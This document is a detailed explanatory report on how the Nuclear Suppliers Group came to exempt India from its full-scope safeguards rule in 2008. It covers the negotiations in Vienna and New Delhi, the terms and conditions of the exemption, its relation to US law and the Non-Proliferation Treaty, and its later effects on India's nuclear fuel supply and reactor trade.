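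### Why the order of the steps mattered

In March 2006 India and the United States agreed on a separation plan. India would place eight more of its power reactors under safeguards by 2014, bringing the total to 14 of 22. It kept the other eight, its fast breeder reactors and its enrichment plants outside safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

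Congress then passed the Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006. It allowed him to exempt India from several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, including full-scope safeguards, but only after he certified that seven conditions had been met. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) lists them. Among other things, India had to produce a credible separation plan and complete nearly all the legal steps towards a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to decide by consensus to allow the trade. Congress would then vote on the 123 agreement itself, whose text the two governments finished in July 2007.

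The order reflected how little the parties trusted one another. India did not want to open reactors to inspectors before it was sure that suppliers would sell to it. Anil Kakodkar, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, said India would identify a facility as civilian only if the facility benefited from full nuclear trade. Sceptical suppliers such as Ireland refused to take a position until they had seen everything, including the safeguards agreement. Congress wanted the suppliers to decide first, so that American law would not change before the international rule did.

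The order of approvals also shifted bargaining power, because each body that approved the deal made it harder for the next to refuse. By making the suppliers' decision a precondition, Congress prevented the administration from going ahead alone but gave up its own best chance to influence the terms. Before the suppliers met, Squassoni (2008) pointed out in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that their decision would matter more than the vote in Congress, because it would open nuclear trade between India and the rest of the world whatever the United States did afterwards.

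### The fight in New Delhi

An Indian government can conclude an international agreement without parliament's approval, but Singh's coalition needed the votes of the Left Front, a group of communist and other leftist parties, to stay in office. The Left Front opposed the deal, and when the text of the 123 agreement was ready, it threatened to withdraw its support if the government began safeguards talks with the IAEA.

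The government waited until November 2007, when the Left Front let it open the talks on the understanding that it would bring the result to a joint political committee before going to the IAEA's board. The government never showed the committee the text. On 9 July 2008 the IAEA circulated the draft to its board members at India's request, and four Left Front parties left the coalition the same day. Singh narrowly won a vote of confidence on 22 July. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan and several other members had expressed strong reservations.

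The delay had used up most of a year, and Bush's officials now had a few months to get the deal through the suppliers and Congress before he left office in January 2009. Singh had nearly lost his government over the deal, and the opposition was watching for any sign that he had signed away India's right to test. The American ambassador in Wellington cited Singh's weakness at home to Goff, warning that India might shelve the deal if the suppliers' demands became too difficult for him politically.

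### The first draft

In March 2006 the United States showed the suppliers a draft exemption that would let a government sell to India as long as it was "satisfied that India continues to fully meet" its commitments. The Indian Express' *Before NSG, US gives India waiver draft* (2008) reported that American and Indian officials exchanged new drafts in late July 2008, before the other suppliers had seen one, and that India wanted to keep out any explicit link between nuclear testing and a cut-off in supply. The resulting draft, which the United States sent on 6 August to Germany, the group's chair that year, no longer required the seller to be "satisfied" that India was meeting its commitments.

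The August draft listed India's promises and stated that members had adopted a new policy "in view of the above". It made no provision for ending trade if India conducted a nuclear test and did not prohibit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. For follow-up, it required only that members keep in contact and consult. It also envisaged India's "participation" in decisions on future changes to the guidelines. Arms Control Wonk's *India NSG Exemption in Danger?* (2008) quotes one diplomat's complaint to Reuters that "there are no conditions".

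When the 45 members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland acted as a group. *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (Varadarajan, 2008) reproduces their opening speech. The six did not oppose the exemption. They accepted that India needed energy, called their amendments constructive and said that all the substantive ones rested on concepts already found in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws or existing supply agreements. This argument was awkward for the Americans to answer because one of those laws was the Hyde Act, and American law already provided for ending trade after an Indian test. The six were in effect asking the United States to let all the members adopt the American rule.

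Members proposed around 50 amendments. The main ones would have ended trade automatically if India conducted a nuclear test, banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and set up regular reviews of India's conduct. New Zealand also wanted India to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. It did not ask India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the treaty banning nuclear tests, Goff said in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008).

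After the meeting the Americans pressed India to accept some of these demands. Indian officials refused the ones they thought would kill the deal, and after 24 hours of talks the two governments agreed on a revised draft on 29 August. Under this draft, the exemption was now "based on" India's commitments, and members would tell each other about approved sales. Any member's concerns could lead to consultations under paragraph 16 of the existing guidelines, which covers nuclear tests and other violations. Outlook India published the text in *The New US Proposal*.

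Critics and supporters disagreed about how much these changes mattered. In *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Kimball (2008) dismissed them as cosmetic, correctly noting that paragraph 16 already allowed members to meet after a test. In *New NSG draft has small but significant changes*, Varadarajan (2008) considered the closer link to India's promises a real concession, although it did not make the exemption conditional on them. Both agreed that nothing in the draft would stop trade automatically.

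Two days before the suppliers met again, Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, released answers that the State Department had given his committee in confidence. The department had said that American promises of fuel were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". In New Delhi, Singh's opponents accused him of telling the public the opposite. In Vienna, countries including New Zealand and Ireland asked why the suppliers should accept less than the United States was demanding for itself.

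### Three days in Vienna

The second meeting opened on 4 September and went badly for India. India was not a member, so its delegation waited in a hotel. That night the Americans told the delegation that opposition was strong and that India should be ready to compromise. A senior Indian official talked of rejecting the terms outright, as India's commerce minister had done at world trade talks in July. Varadarajan (2008) reports this in *Thirty words that saved the day*, written for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*.

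German diplomats had already spent at least a month urging India to issue a statement of its views on non-proliferation, which they thought would reassure the doubters. India was wary of anything that looked like a condition, so it first tried the idea in a letter to the German foreign minister. The letter was well received, and on 5 September Mukherjee issued a public statement.

In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, Mukherjee (2008) affirmed that India remained "committed to a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", would not use nuclear weapons first and would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. He made no new commitments, and a day earlier a spokesperson for his party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it. Yet several governments said afterwards that the statement played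 a decisive part in persuading them, and a European diplomat called it the turning point.

Mukherjee's statement helped because it gave the objectors something to refer to. The six still wanted trade to end automatically after a nuclear test. India would not accept that, and neither would Russia or France, which did not want a committee to make such a decision for them. Norway, the Netherlands and others then proposed mentioning Mukherjee's statement in the sentence that introduced the exemption. After some hesitation, India agreed, as long as the statement itself was not attached. Argentina and Brazil, which wanted to protect their own access to enrichment technology, added that the sentence was "without prejudice to national positions". Indian officials were delighted because they thought this weakened the link to the statement that the objectors had just won.

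Negotiators finished the text shortly before 11:30 p.m. that Friday. Norway and the Netherlands dropped their opposition that day, and Switzerland did so by 1 a.m. on Saturday. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Japan and China had still not accepted the text when the meeting broke up for the night at about 2 a.m.

### China's position

China had openly objected to little. According to diplomats cited in *China 'overestimated' the strength of India's critics at NSG* (Varadarajan, 2008), it quietly supported proposals from the six and then, on the Friday, suggested a series of small changes that seemed designed to slow things down. One would have made it easier for "other states", meaning Pakistan, to seek a similar exemption. Almost every member, including the six, rejected that change.

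As agreement came closer, the Chinese asked for an adjournment to get instructions from Beijing. Few delegates believed them, because the working day in Beijing had already begun. Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room and a junior colleague stayed behind.

Diplomats disagreed about what China was trying to do. One from the group of six believed China had hoped to delay the exemption until India walked away and the six took the blame. Others thought China had never meant to block the decision and was annoyed that the Americans, busy with louder critics, had not consulted it earlier. Bush telephoned President Hu Jintao, and *Nuclear Supplier Group gives India unique "waiver," but only after row* (Kumara and Jayasekera, 2008) credits the call and an open row between Beijing and New Delhi with ending China's opposition. Early on Saturday morning in Vienna, China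 told India directly that it would support the exemption. China's foreign minister later said he was "shocked" by reports that his country had obstructed it.

Both explanations fit the timing. China gave way only when it saw that the smaller countries were about to, and it evidently did not want to be the only member blocking India.

### The last three

Ireland received the most attention, or at least its officials talked most about the attention they received. On 5 September the prime minister, Brian Cowen, received a phone call from his British counterpart, Gordon Brown, a letter from President Nicolas Sarkozy of France and then a call from Bush. Brown and Sarkozy argued that the deal made economic sense, that India needed the energy and that the West needed good relations with India. Sarkozy added that 25 of the 27 European Union members were in favour. In *Ireland's 'David' succumbs to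 nuclear 'Goliaths'*, Fitzgerald cites a source who said that Bush was friendly and did not mention any negative consequences for Ireland.

Austria told Ireland that three countries were too few and too politically exposed to keep holding out, and New Zealand gave similar signals. "Ireland never considered going it alone," a source said. Irish officials also had future Indian investment in mind. A senior Indian official said they knew that none of the holdouts "wanted to be the last man standing", so India and the United States spent the night lobbying them one at a time. By his account, New Zealand was the last to agree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the exemption at 11:56 on Saturday morning, without applause, according to a diplomat who spoke to Reuters.

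The Irish foreign minister, Micheál Martin, defended the decision a month later in Dáil Éireann (2008), the lower house of the Irish parliament. He said Ireland had joined the consensus "reluctantly" once it was clear that a large majority wanted the exemption. Countries that usually stood with Ireland on disarmament did not this time. Brazil and South Africa strongly supported India, and Sweden and Mexico would not block the exemption. When Martin described Ireland as "one small country among many others", the opposition deputy Michael D. Higgins objected that it was "coequal with 44 others". Higgins was right that the rules gave Ireland the same veto as every other member, but Martin was describing the consequences of using it.

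### What the objectors gained

The adopted statement is in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*. It differs from the August draft in several places where the objectors had pushed.

| Subject | Draft of 6 August | Statement of 6 September |
|---|---|---|
| Link between India's promises and trade | "In view of the above" | "Based on" India's commitments, as India reiterated them on 5 September |
| Concerns about India's conduct | Members keep in contact and consult | Members must meet if any of them thinks it necessary, then follow paragraph 16 |
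| Enrichment and reprocessing | No separate mention | The existing guidelines on restraint continue to apply |
| Reporting | None | Members report approved sales of listed nuclear items at each plenary |
| Changes to the guidelines | India participates in decisions | The chair consults India |

Some of these gains were smaller than they look. The August draft already required sales to comply with the rest of the guidelines, which included the advice to show restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. The objectors got more from the meeting itself, where governments told them that no member intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology and that members would consider India's record before approving any sale. Ireland put its understanding of the first assurance on record. The Americans had also persuaded some countries not to insist on a ban by pointing to separate talks on a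 general rule, which would probably limit such sales to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The objectors did not get the terms on testing that they had asked for, and several tried to make up for it in national statements. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan said the "logical consequence" would be to end trade, according to Kimball (2008), in *Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"*. These statements showed how the objectors would probably react to a test, but they did not bind France or Russia. Before 6 September, any one objector could have vetoed the exemption. Afterwards, objectors had the right to call a meeting, but the group could cut off supply only by consensus, so any one member could keep the exemption in place.

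Their governments presented this as a success. China Daily's *Nuclear supplier countries approve US-India deal* (2008) reported Austria's announcement that it had secured a formal pledge from India, but India had been making the same pledge for years. Goff was more measured, saying in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that India's statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree" and that "in the end we accepted the consensus reached".

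### Paris, Moscow and the vote in Congress

France and Russia had negotiated nuclear agreements with India and were waiting for the suppliers to decide. Sarkozy's letter to Cowen gives France's stated reasons, but the French reactor builder AREVA also wanted Indian orders. Russia was already building at Kudankulam and had offered to build more reactors there under the old agreement. Singh's government had declined to sign until the exemption was granted, to avoid a misunderstanding with Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *India Gets NSG Waiver* (2008) called the outcome a good day for AREVA and Russia's Atomstroyexport, and doubted that the American company Westinghouse would do as well.

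This competition shaped the last step, approval by Congress. In August, Berman had warned Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that Congress could not rush the agreement through if the suppliers' exemption left out the Hyde Act's conditions. The exemption left out the most important ones, including the end of trade after a nuclear test. But other countries could now sell to India, so rejecting the agreement would mainly have hurt American companies. India also made approval more attractive. Mukherjee said India would wait for Congress before going ahead with other suppliers' contracts, and on 10 September India's foreign secretary wrote that it intended to negotiate with American firms for at least 10,000 megawatts of reactors.

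Bush submitted the agreement that same day. The law required Congress to wait for 30 days of continuous session, but fewer than 30 remained before the end of the year's business, so Congress passed a new law that removed the waiting period. Berman supported it after Rice promised to make a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty the "highest priority" at the suppliers' next meeting. A Senate committee voted 15 to 4 against making the agreement depend on such a ban. The full Senate also rejected an amendment stating that trade would end if India conducted a nuclear test, because the bill's managers argued that existing law already covered this.

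India had still not given the IAEA its formal list of civilian facilities, so Congress required that the eventual list not be "materially inconsistent" with the separation plan. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate by 86 to 13 on 1 October. France signed its own agreement with India on 30 September, and Russia did so on 5 December. The American agreement entered into force on 6 December.

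## What did India's exemption allow, and on what conditions?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) set out India's exemption in a statement of five numbered paragraphs. The first gives the members' aims, the second lists steps India had taken, and the third changes what members may sell. The last two cover consulting India on later changes to the guidelines and publishing the statement. The exemption has no expiry date or review schedule.

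### What suppliers could now sell

The third paragraph allows members to supply India with Trigger List items despite paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the group's guidelines. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the version then in force. Paragraph 4(a) requires full-scope safeguards, and the other two make exceptions for safety and for agreements made before the April 1992 cutoff. Suppliers therefore no longer had to argue, as Russia had done, that a sale to India was essential for safety or came under an old contract.

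The rest of the guidelines still applied. A supplier needs India's formal assurance that it will not use the goods in a nuclear explosive, and India must protect them against theft. If India passes them on, the new owner must give the same assurances. Under paragraph 10, suppliers should approve a sale only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Paragraph 4(e) lets each government add stricter conditions.

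Members may supply only civilian facilities that are under IAEA safeguards. This limit serves part of the purpose of the condition it replaced, which required safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities, because inspectors can still track whatever foreign suppliers send. Without it, a supplier could have sold uranium for a reactor that makes plutonium for weapons, which would also have violated Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

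A parallel clause covers dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* advise suppliers to consider, among other factors, whether the buyer has joined the treaty or a similar one and accepted full-scope safeguards. Members agreed to disregard that factor for India, along with a related one about facilities in countries outside such treaties.

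Enrichment and reprocessing stayed under paragraphs 6 and 7, which in 2008 advised suppliers to show restraint and to encourage multinational plants instead of national ones. The buyer of an enrichment plant was also supposed to agree not to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. Treating these technologies separately made sense because inspectors can count the fuel that goes into a reactor, but they cannot stop engineers from using what they learn at a safeguarded enrichment plant to improve an unsafeguarded one. India had both enrichment and reprocessing plants outside safeguards.

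At each plenary, members must tell one another which Trigger List sales to India they have approved. Because they report sales only after approval, other members cannot use this clause to stop one. The statement also invites members to share information about their own agreements with India. Any member that sees a problem can require the others to meet.

### What India had promised

The statement lists seven sets of "commitments and actions" and describes them as steps India had taken voluntarily. Only a few created international legal duties. The most important was India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which entered into force in May 2009. India also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, and did so that month. The standard protocol helps inspectors find undeclared nuclear activities, but India's version omits most of the standard provisions and requires only information about nuclear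 exports, according to the Congressional Research Service.

India's export controls legally bind Indian companies, though India's parliament can amend the law. India also declared in a letter to the IAEA that it would adhere to the suppliers' guidelines. This declaration is a political commitment, just as the guidelines are for the group's members.

India's other promises were policies not to transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and to work towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. India could resume testing without breaking any of its agreements. Supporting the treaty did not commit India to stop production in the meantime, and Prime Minister Singh told parliament in 2006 that India would not stop.

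The 123 agreement does not mention testing, so it is hard to see how the deal turned India's test moratorium into an obligation to the United States, as some of its American supporters argued. Robert Einhorn, a non-proliferation specialist then at a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2005 that several of India's pledges were "simply reaffirmations of existing positions". The Indian embassy also described all the pledges except those on safeguards as existing policy.

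### The separation plan

India's safeguards commitments covered the facilities it chose to call civilian. Under the 2006 separation plan, it added eight power reactors (four in Rajasthan, two in Uttar Pradesh and two in Gujarat) to six that were already under safeguards or due to be. It excluded its eight other power reactors, its fast breeders and enrichment plants, a prototype naval reactor, nearly all reprocessing, and two research reactors, Dhruva and CIRUS. CIRUS had produced the plutonium for the 1974 explosion, and India shut it down at the end of 2010.

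India kept a facility off its civilian list if it stood within a larger site of "strategic significance", even when the facility itself did no military work. It also decided that supplying electricity to the public grid did not make a reactor civilian, so some reactors on the military side continued to supply the grid. India can decide whether to open any new reactor to inspection, but a reactor that receives foreign supplies must be under safeguards.

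The Bush administration defended the plan by arguing that it covered more than a token number of facilities and that the safeguards would be permanent. However, several of the unsafeguarded reactors were similar to the newly safeguarded ones, so Indian staff could use foreign advice on running the safeguarded reactors to run the others, and inspectors could not prevent this.

### How India's safeguards differ from full-scope ones

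Under a full-scope agreement, a country must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors can investigate whether it has left anything out. India's agreement follows an older model for individual facilities, according to a cover note by the IAEA (2008). The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) covers facilities that India lists in an annex, foreign supplies that come with a safeguards requirement, and nuclear material produced from either. India adds a facility to the annex "on the basis of its sole determination". The annex was blank when the two sides signed the agreement in February 2009. In October, India submitted a list of 14 facilities.

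Once material is under safeguards, they continue to apply when it is processed or moved. If a listed reactor burns Indian uranium, the plutonium in the used fuel comes under safeguards, and so does any material that India later produces with that plutonium. If India moves the fuel to an unlisted reprocessing plant, it must notify the IAEA beforehand, and safeguards apply to the plant while the fuel is there. But inspectors have no right to check how much plutonium the unlisted Dhruva reactor makes. The agreement also requires the IAEA not to hinder India's use of materials and technology that it developed independently.

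Safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work, so India cannot withdraw a listed reactor at will. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers, or until both sides agree to terminate it.

Critics worried about a sentence in the preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which says that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted. The agreement does not define these measures, and Kakodkar, of India's Atomic Energy Commission, described them only as "unspecified sovereign actions". This raised the question of whether India could withdraw a reactor or its fuel from safeguards. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, told its board that the specific rules on termination override general clauses.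 His reading fits the text better, since those rules are detailed and the preamble creates no separate procedure for withdrawal. Even an Indian critique, the *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet* (2008), found few features specific to India outside the preamble.

### Three sets of conditions

The suppliers' statement sets out what all members may sell. The Hyde Act, a US law, controls American exports. The 123 agreement sets out what the United States and India promised each other. All three concern the same deal, but their terms differ.

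| Subject | Suppliers' statement | Hyde Act | 123 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian nuclear test | Members consult and try to agree on a response | Keeps the existing rule that US exports must end | Does not mention tests; either side may terminate with a year's notice |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Paragraphs 6 and 7 apply | Bans US exports, except for certain multinational projects | Allows transfers only if both sides amend the agreement |
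| Fuel from other countries if US supply stops | No specific provision | US policy is to prevent it if US law ended the supply | The United States will help India restore its supply |
| Fuel reserve | No provision | Should match reasonable operating needs | The United States will support a reserve to cover disruptions over the reactors' lifetime |

In the Hyde Act, the U.S. Congress (2006) let the president waive the requirement for full-scope safeguards and the penalties for India's past tests and continuing weapons work, but not the penalty for a future test. Congress also required exports to end if an Indian company or citizen made a significant transfer that broke the suppliers' guidelines or those of the Missile Technology Control Regime, although the president could make exceptions.

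India got more reassuring language in its 123 agreement with the United States, the *Agreement for Cooperation*. If fuel supplies stopped despite other precautions, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them. The agreement also rules out interference with India's military nuclear facilities. It lets India reprocess used American fuel, but only in a new, dedicated plant under safeguards. The two governments agreed on the reprocessing procedures in 2010.

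The promise to find other suppliers seems to contradict the Hyde Act. The State Department reconciled them by saying that the promise covered only disruptions that were not India's fault. Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments and did not legally bind the United States. When Congress approved the 123 agreement in 2008, it added that nothing in the agreement superseded the Hyde Act, according to CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. American officials therefore had to follow the Hyde Act if the two conflicted, but India had agreed only to the 123 agreement. In February 2008 Shyam Saran, the Indian prime minister's special envoy, had maintained that India was entitled to build up enough fuel for the lifetime of its reactors.

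Bush had not fully accepted the Hyde Act either. When he signed it, he declined to adopt its declarations of policy as his own (Bush, 2006). One of these was to discourage other suppliers from replacing American exports after a cut-off, and Congress repeated that policy in the 2008 law.

### What would happen if India tested a weapon

If India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from an unsafeguarded reactor, it would not violate its safeguards agreement, and its civilian reactors would remain under inspection. If the plutonium came from a safeguarded reactor, India would have broken its promise not to use such material for weapons. The IAEA's board would then call on India to remedy the breach and could take further measures if it did not.

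Any single member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could call a meeting. Under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, members should consult promptly to establish what happened. Meanwhile, they should avoid undermining any measures other members take, and each should consider suspending its own Trigger List sales. They should then agree on a response, which "could include the termination of nuclear transfers". But no government has to suspend sales, and one member's objection could block a common cut-off. New Zealand, which said in 2008 that a test would void the exemption, could apply that view only to its own exports.

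The United States would have less freedom to continue exports after an Indian test. Once the president determined that India had exploded a device, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not issue licences for American reactors or fuel. The NRC's *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports* applies this rule to any non-nuclear-weapon state that has tested since 10 March 1978, and American law still classes India as one. The president could seek to continue exports by determining that stopping them would seriously harm non-proliferation goals or endanger US security. Congress would have 60 days to oppose that decision.

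The United States could also choose to give a year's notice to end the 123 agreement, stop cooperating before the year was up and demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied. It would first have to consult India and consider whether India had acted because of a changed security environment or similar actions by other states, such as a recent Pakistani or Chinese test. It could still terminate the agreement even if India had acted for one of these reasons.

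Russia would be expected to join the suppliers' consultations and consider suspending its sales, but it could continue them. In 2009 President Dmitry Medvedev reportedly changed Russia's export rules to allow nuclear sales to India for safeguarded installations. According to India's foreign ministry, an agreement the two countries initialled that December provides for Russian fuel supplies even if the agreement ends. The United States would presumably press Russia to stop, but Russia could veto a cut-off by the group. India could also use any fuel it had stockpiled. American exporters would therefore be the most certain to lose sales, although their government had done the most to obtain the exemption.

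### Was the exemption "clean"?

Indian officials called the exemption a "clean waiver", meaning that it came without special restrictions. They were right that a nuclear test would not automatically end trade. Their claim was weaker for enrichment and reprocessing, because the exemption left these subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, and the suppliers rewrote both paragraphs at a meeting in Noordwijk in June 2011.

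Under the new text, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), suppliers "should not authorise" transfers of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the buyer belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it. The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and either an Additional Protocol or an approved regional arrangement. India could not meet the treaty or safeguards requirements without giving up its nuclear weapons. Under the old text, suppliers judged for themselves what restraint meant, so a government could in principle have sold India the technology and still claimed to follow the guidelines.

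India was only one of the members' reasons for writing the rule. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* traces it to seven years of debate after the exposure of a nuclear black market run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. But Rice had also promised Congress that she would seek this rule, and it gave the six members that objected in 2008 much of what they had failed to get in Vienna.

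According to DNA (2011), Indian officials objected that a general decision could not override one made specifically for India, and that the group could not back out of its promises when India had kept its own. Lawyers often give a specific rule priority over a general one, but that helps India only if the two conflict. The 2008 exemption itself made these sales subject to paragraphs 6 and 7. It also required compliance with the other guidelines "as revised", which suggests that the members expected to change them. India could reply that "as revised" does not appear directly after the reference to paragraphs 6 and 7, so the exemption might mean the 2008 versions of those paragraphs. But even those versions contained no promise to India. Rajiv Nayan, an analyst at a state-funded institute in New Delhi, told Devraj that the group had never explicitly assured India of this technology.

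India had a legitimate complaint about the process, because other governments had narrowed what it could buy and it had no vote. But it lost little in practice. The Hyde Act already banned most American sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and India already had its own plants for both. France's 2008 agreement with India did not cover such sales either, which made it easy for France's ambassador to say in July 2011 that the new rule left the principles of India's exemption intact.

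### Did the exemption conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The exemption is consistent with Article III.2 of the treaty because it requires safeguards on what suppliers send. The stronger legal objection comes from Article I, which forbids nuclear-weapon states "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make nuclear weapons. India is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition.

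India had little uranium of its own and needed it for both electricity and weapons. A panel of nuclear experts concluded in 2006 that this shortage was holding back India's production of weapon-grade plutonium. If India could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could use more of its own uranium for weapons. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had recommended this strategy in *The Times of India* in December 2005, urging India to classify as many reactors as possible as civilian and run them on imported fuel.

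The Bush administration replied that India could already expand its arsenal with its own resources, and that no evidence showed India planned to use the extra uranium for weapons. It also argued that India would no longer be able to make weapons material in the eight additional reactors under safeguards. The Congressional Research Service found that these arguments did not refute the basic point that imports would leave India with more domestic uranium for weapons. It considered India's intentions irrelevant to whether the United States was complying with the treaty. In October 2008 Bush certified that the agreement was consistent with Article I but did not explain why.

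A better defence is that the treaty allows safeguarded supply and does not explicitly prohibit trade with countries that have not joined. Any sale of fuel to a country with both reactors and weapons may free some of its own uranium for weapons. If that were enough to break Article I, safeguards on the fuel could never make such a sale lawful. Article I arguably forbids only help with weapons work, not every indirect benefit, although the phrase "in any way" is broad enough to support the critics' view also. The article applies only to the five nuclear-weapon states, so it would not cover uranium from Canada or Kazakhstan.

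Critics also thought the deal would encourage India's weapons programme by accepting it. Ashton Carter, then a Harvard professor and later US defence secretary, told senators in 2005 that India had obtained "de-facto recognition of its nuclear weapons status". Rice denied that the United States recognised India as a nuclear-weapon state or sought to legitimise its programme. She was legally right, because a suppliers' decision cannot change the treaty's definition. But the exemption let India choose which facilities to open to inspectors and still buy from abroad, a privilege that the treaty's inspection system otherwise reserves for the five nuclear-weapon states.

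The treaty's members had rejected that combination in 1995, at the conference that extended the treaty indefinitely. They endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and supported the principle that countries outside the treaty should not receive the same help as members in good standing. They did so again in 2000. The American ambassador said then that some people had asked whether to relax the principle for India and Pakistan, and that the answer was "clearly no".

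The exemption departed from the 1995 decision. Its defenders can reply that a conference decision is a political commitment and does not amend the treaty, so suppliers could depart from it without breaking the treaty's text. This answers the legal objection, but it is a weaker answer to countries that had given up nuclear weapons. They agreed in 1995 to make that promise permanent, after being told at the same conference that states outside the treaty would not get equal access to nuclear trade.

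## What followed from India's exemption?

Supporters of the exemption expected it to expand India's nuclear power, bring orders to American reactor builders and draw India and the United States closer together. Critics expected India to make nuclear weapons faster and other governments to take the rules less seriously. India got nuclear fuel and moved much closer to the United States. But it has yet to buy an American reactor, and its arsenal seems to have grown at roughly the same pace as before the exemption.

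### Fuel and reactors

The clearest effect was on India's fuel supply. In 2008 India had 17 power reactors with a combined capacity of 4.1 gigawatts, but so little uranium that they ran at about half their capacity. France's AREVA delivered 300 tonnes of uranium in 2009, and Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Canada also became suppliers. Kazakhstan agreed to sell 5,000 tonnes between 2015 and 2019. By 2011–12 the reactors were running at nearly 80 per cent of capacity. Indian mines also increased their output, but the old condition would have ruled out nearly all the imports.

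India kept its promise to open 14 reactors to inspection. Four were already under safeguards before the separation plan, according to the Indian physicist Rajaraman, and India had added the rest by the end of 2014. But *Countries*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, reports that only 0.4 tonnes of the about 11 tonnes of plutonium India has separated from used fuel is under safeguards.

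India's nuclear capacity had reached 8.78 gigawatts by July 2026, more than double the 2008 figure, according to ANI's *India's Nuclear Ambitions* (2026). But little of the new construction resulted from the exemption. Two reactors at Kudankulam, which Russia agreed before 1992 to build, provide 2 gigawatts of the increase. The rest came from reactors of Indian design. None of the capacity in July 2026 came from reactors that foreign companies sold to India after the exemption.

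Russia has started building four more reactors at Kudankulam. The exemption permitted them, although Russia might have built them anyway, since it had already shown that it would interpret the rules loosely for India.

India's planners once hoped for 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. The government now aims for 22 gigawatts by 2031–32 and 100 by 2047. Fuel is no longer the main obstacle to these targets, but reactors are expensive and slow to build, and India's laws long kept investors away.

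### Why American companies sold no reactors

The Congressional Research Service noted that India made many nuclear agreements with other countries after 2008, while American companies had not begun to trade. The main reason was a law India passed in August 2010 on who pays for a nuclear accident.

Most countries with nuclear power hold a plant's operator liable for an accident, whoever caused it. Victims then know whom to claim from, and a company that sells a reactor for a fixed price does not risk being ruined by a disaster decades later. Manmohan Singh's government introduced a bill along these lines. In *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2023), Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment and one of the nuclear deal's best-known supporters, recounts how the bill went wrong. While parliament was debating it, a court judgment revived public anger over the 1984 gas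 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which had killed thousands. Singh had no majority of his own, and the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) was hostile to the nuclear deal.

The resulting law made the operator liable but let it recover money from its suppliers. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that the operator could do so if the contract allowed it, if the supplier had provided defective equipment or substandard services, or if someone had caused the accident deliberately. The second ground worried suppliers because they could not remove it by contract. The Indian government later published reassurances about the limits of a supplier's liability and started an insurance pool. But Indian courts would have decided what the law meant after an accident, so a ministry's interpretation gave suppliers only limited assurance.

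Russia's state company Rosatom kept building because Moscow could absorb the risk. France's EDF, which took over the plan to build six reactors at Jaitapur, had still not signed a contract when Tellis wrote in 2023, partly because of liability. Westinghouse had talked for years about six reactors in Andhra Pradesh but would not commit without lasting protection. Other problems also contributed to the delay. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2017 after large losses on American reactors, and new nuclear plants had become hard to justify on cost. Tellis concedes that both governments lost interest for a long time and worked on other parts of the relationship.

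A 1962 law created a second legal barrier by letting only state-owned companies own and operate nuclear plants, so a foreign company could sell equipment but not invest directly, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*.

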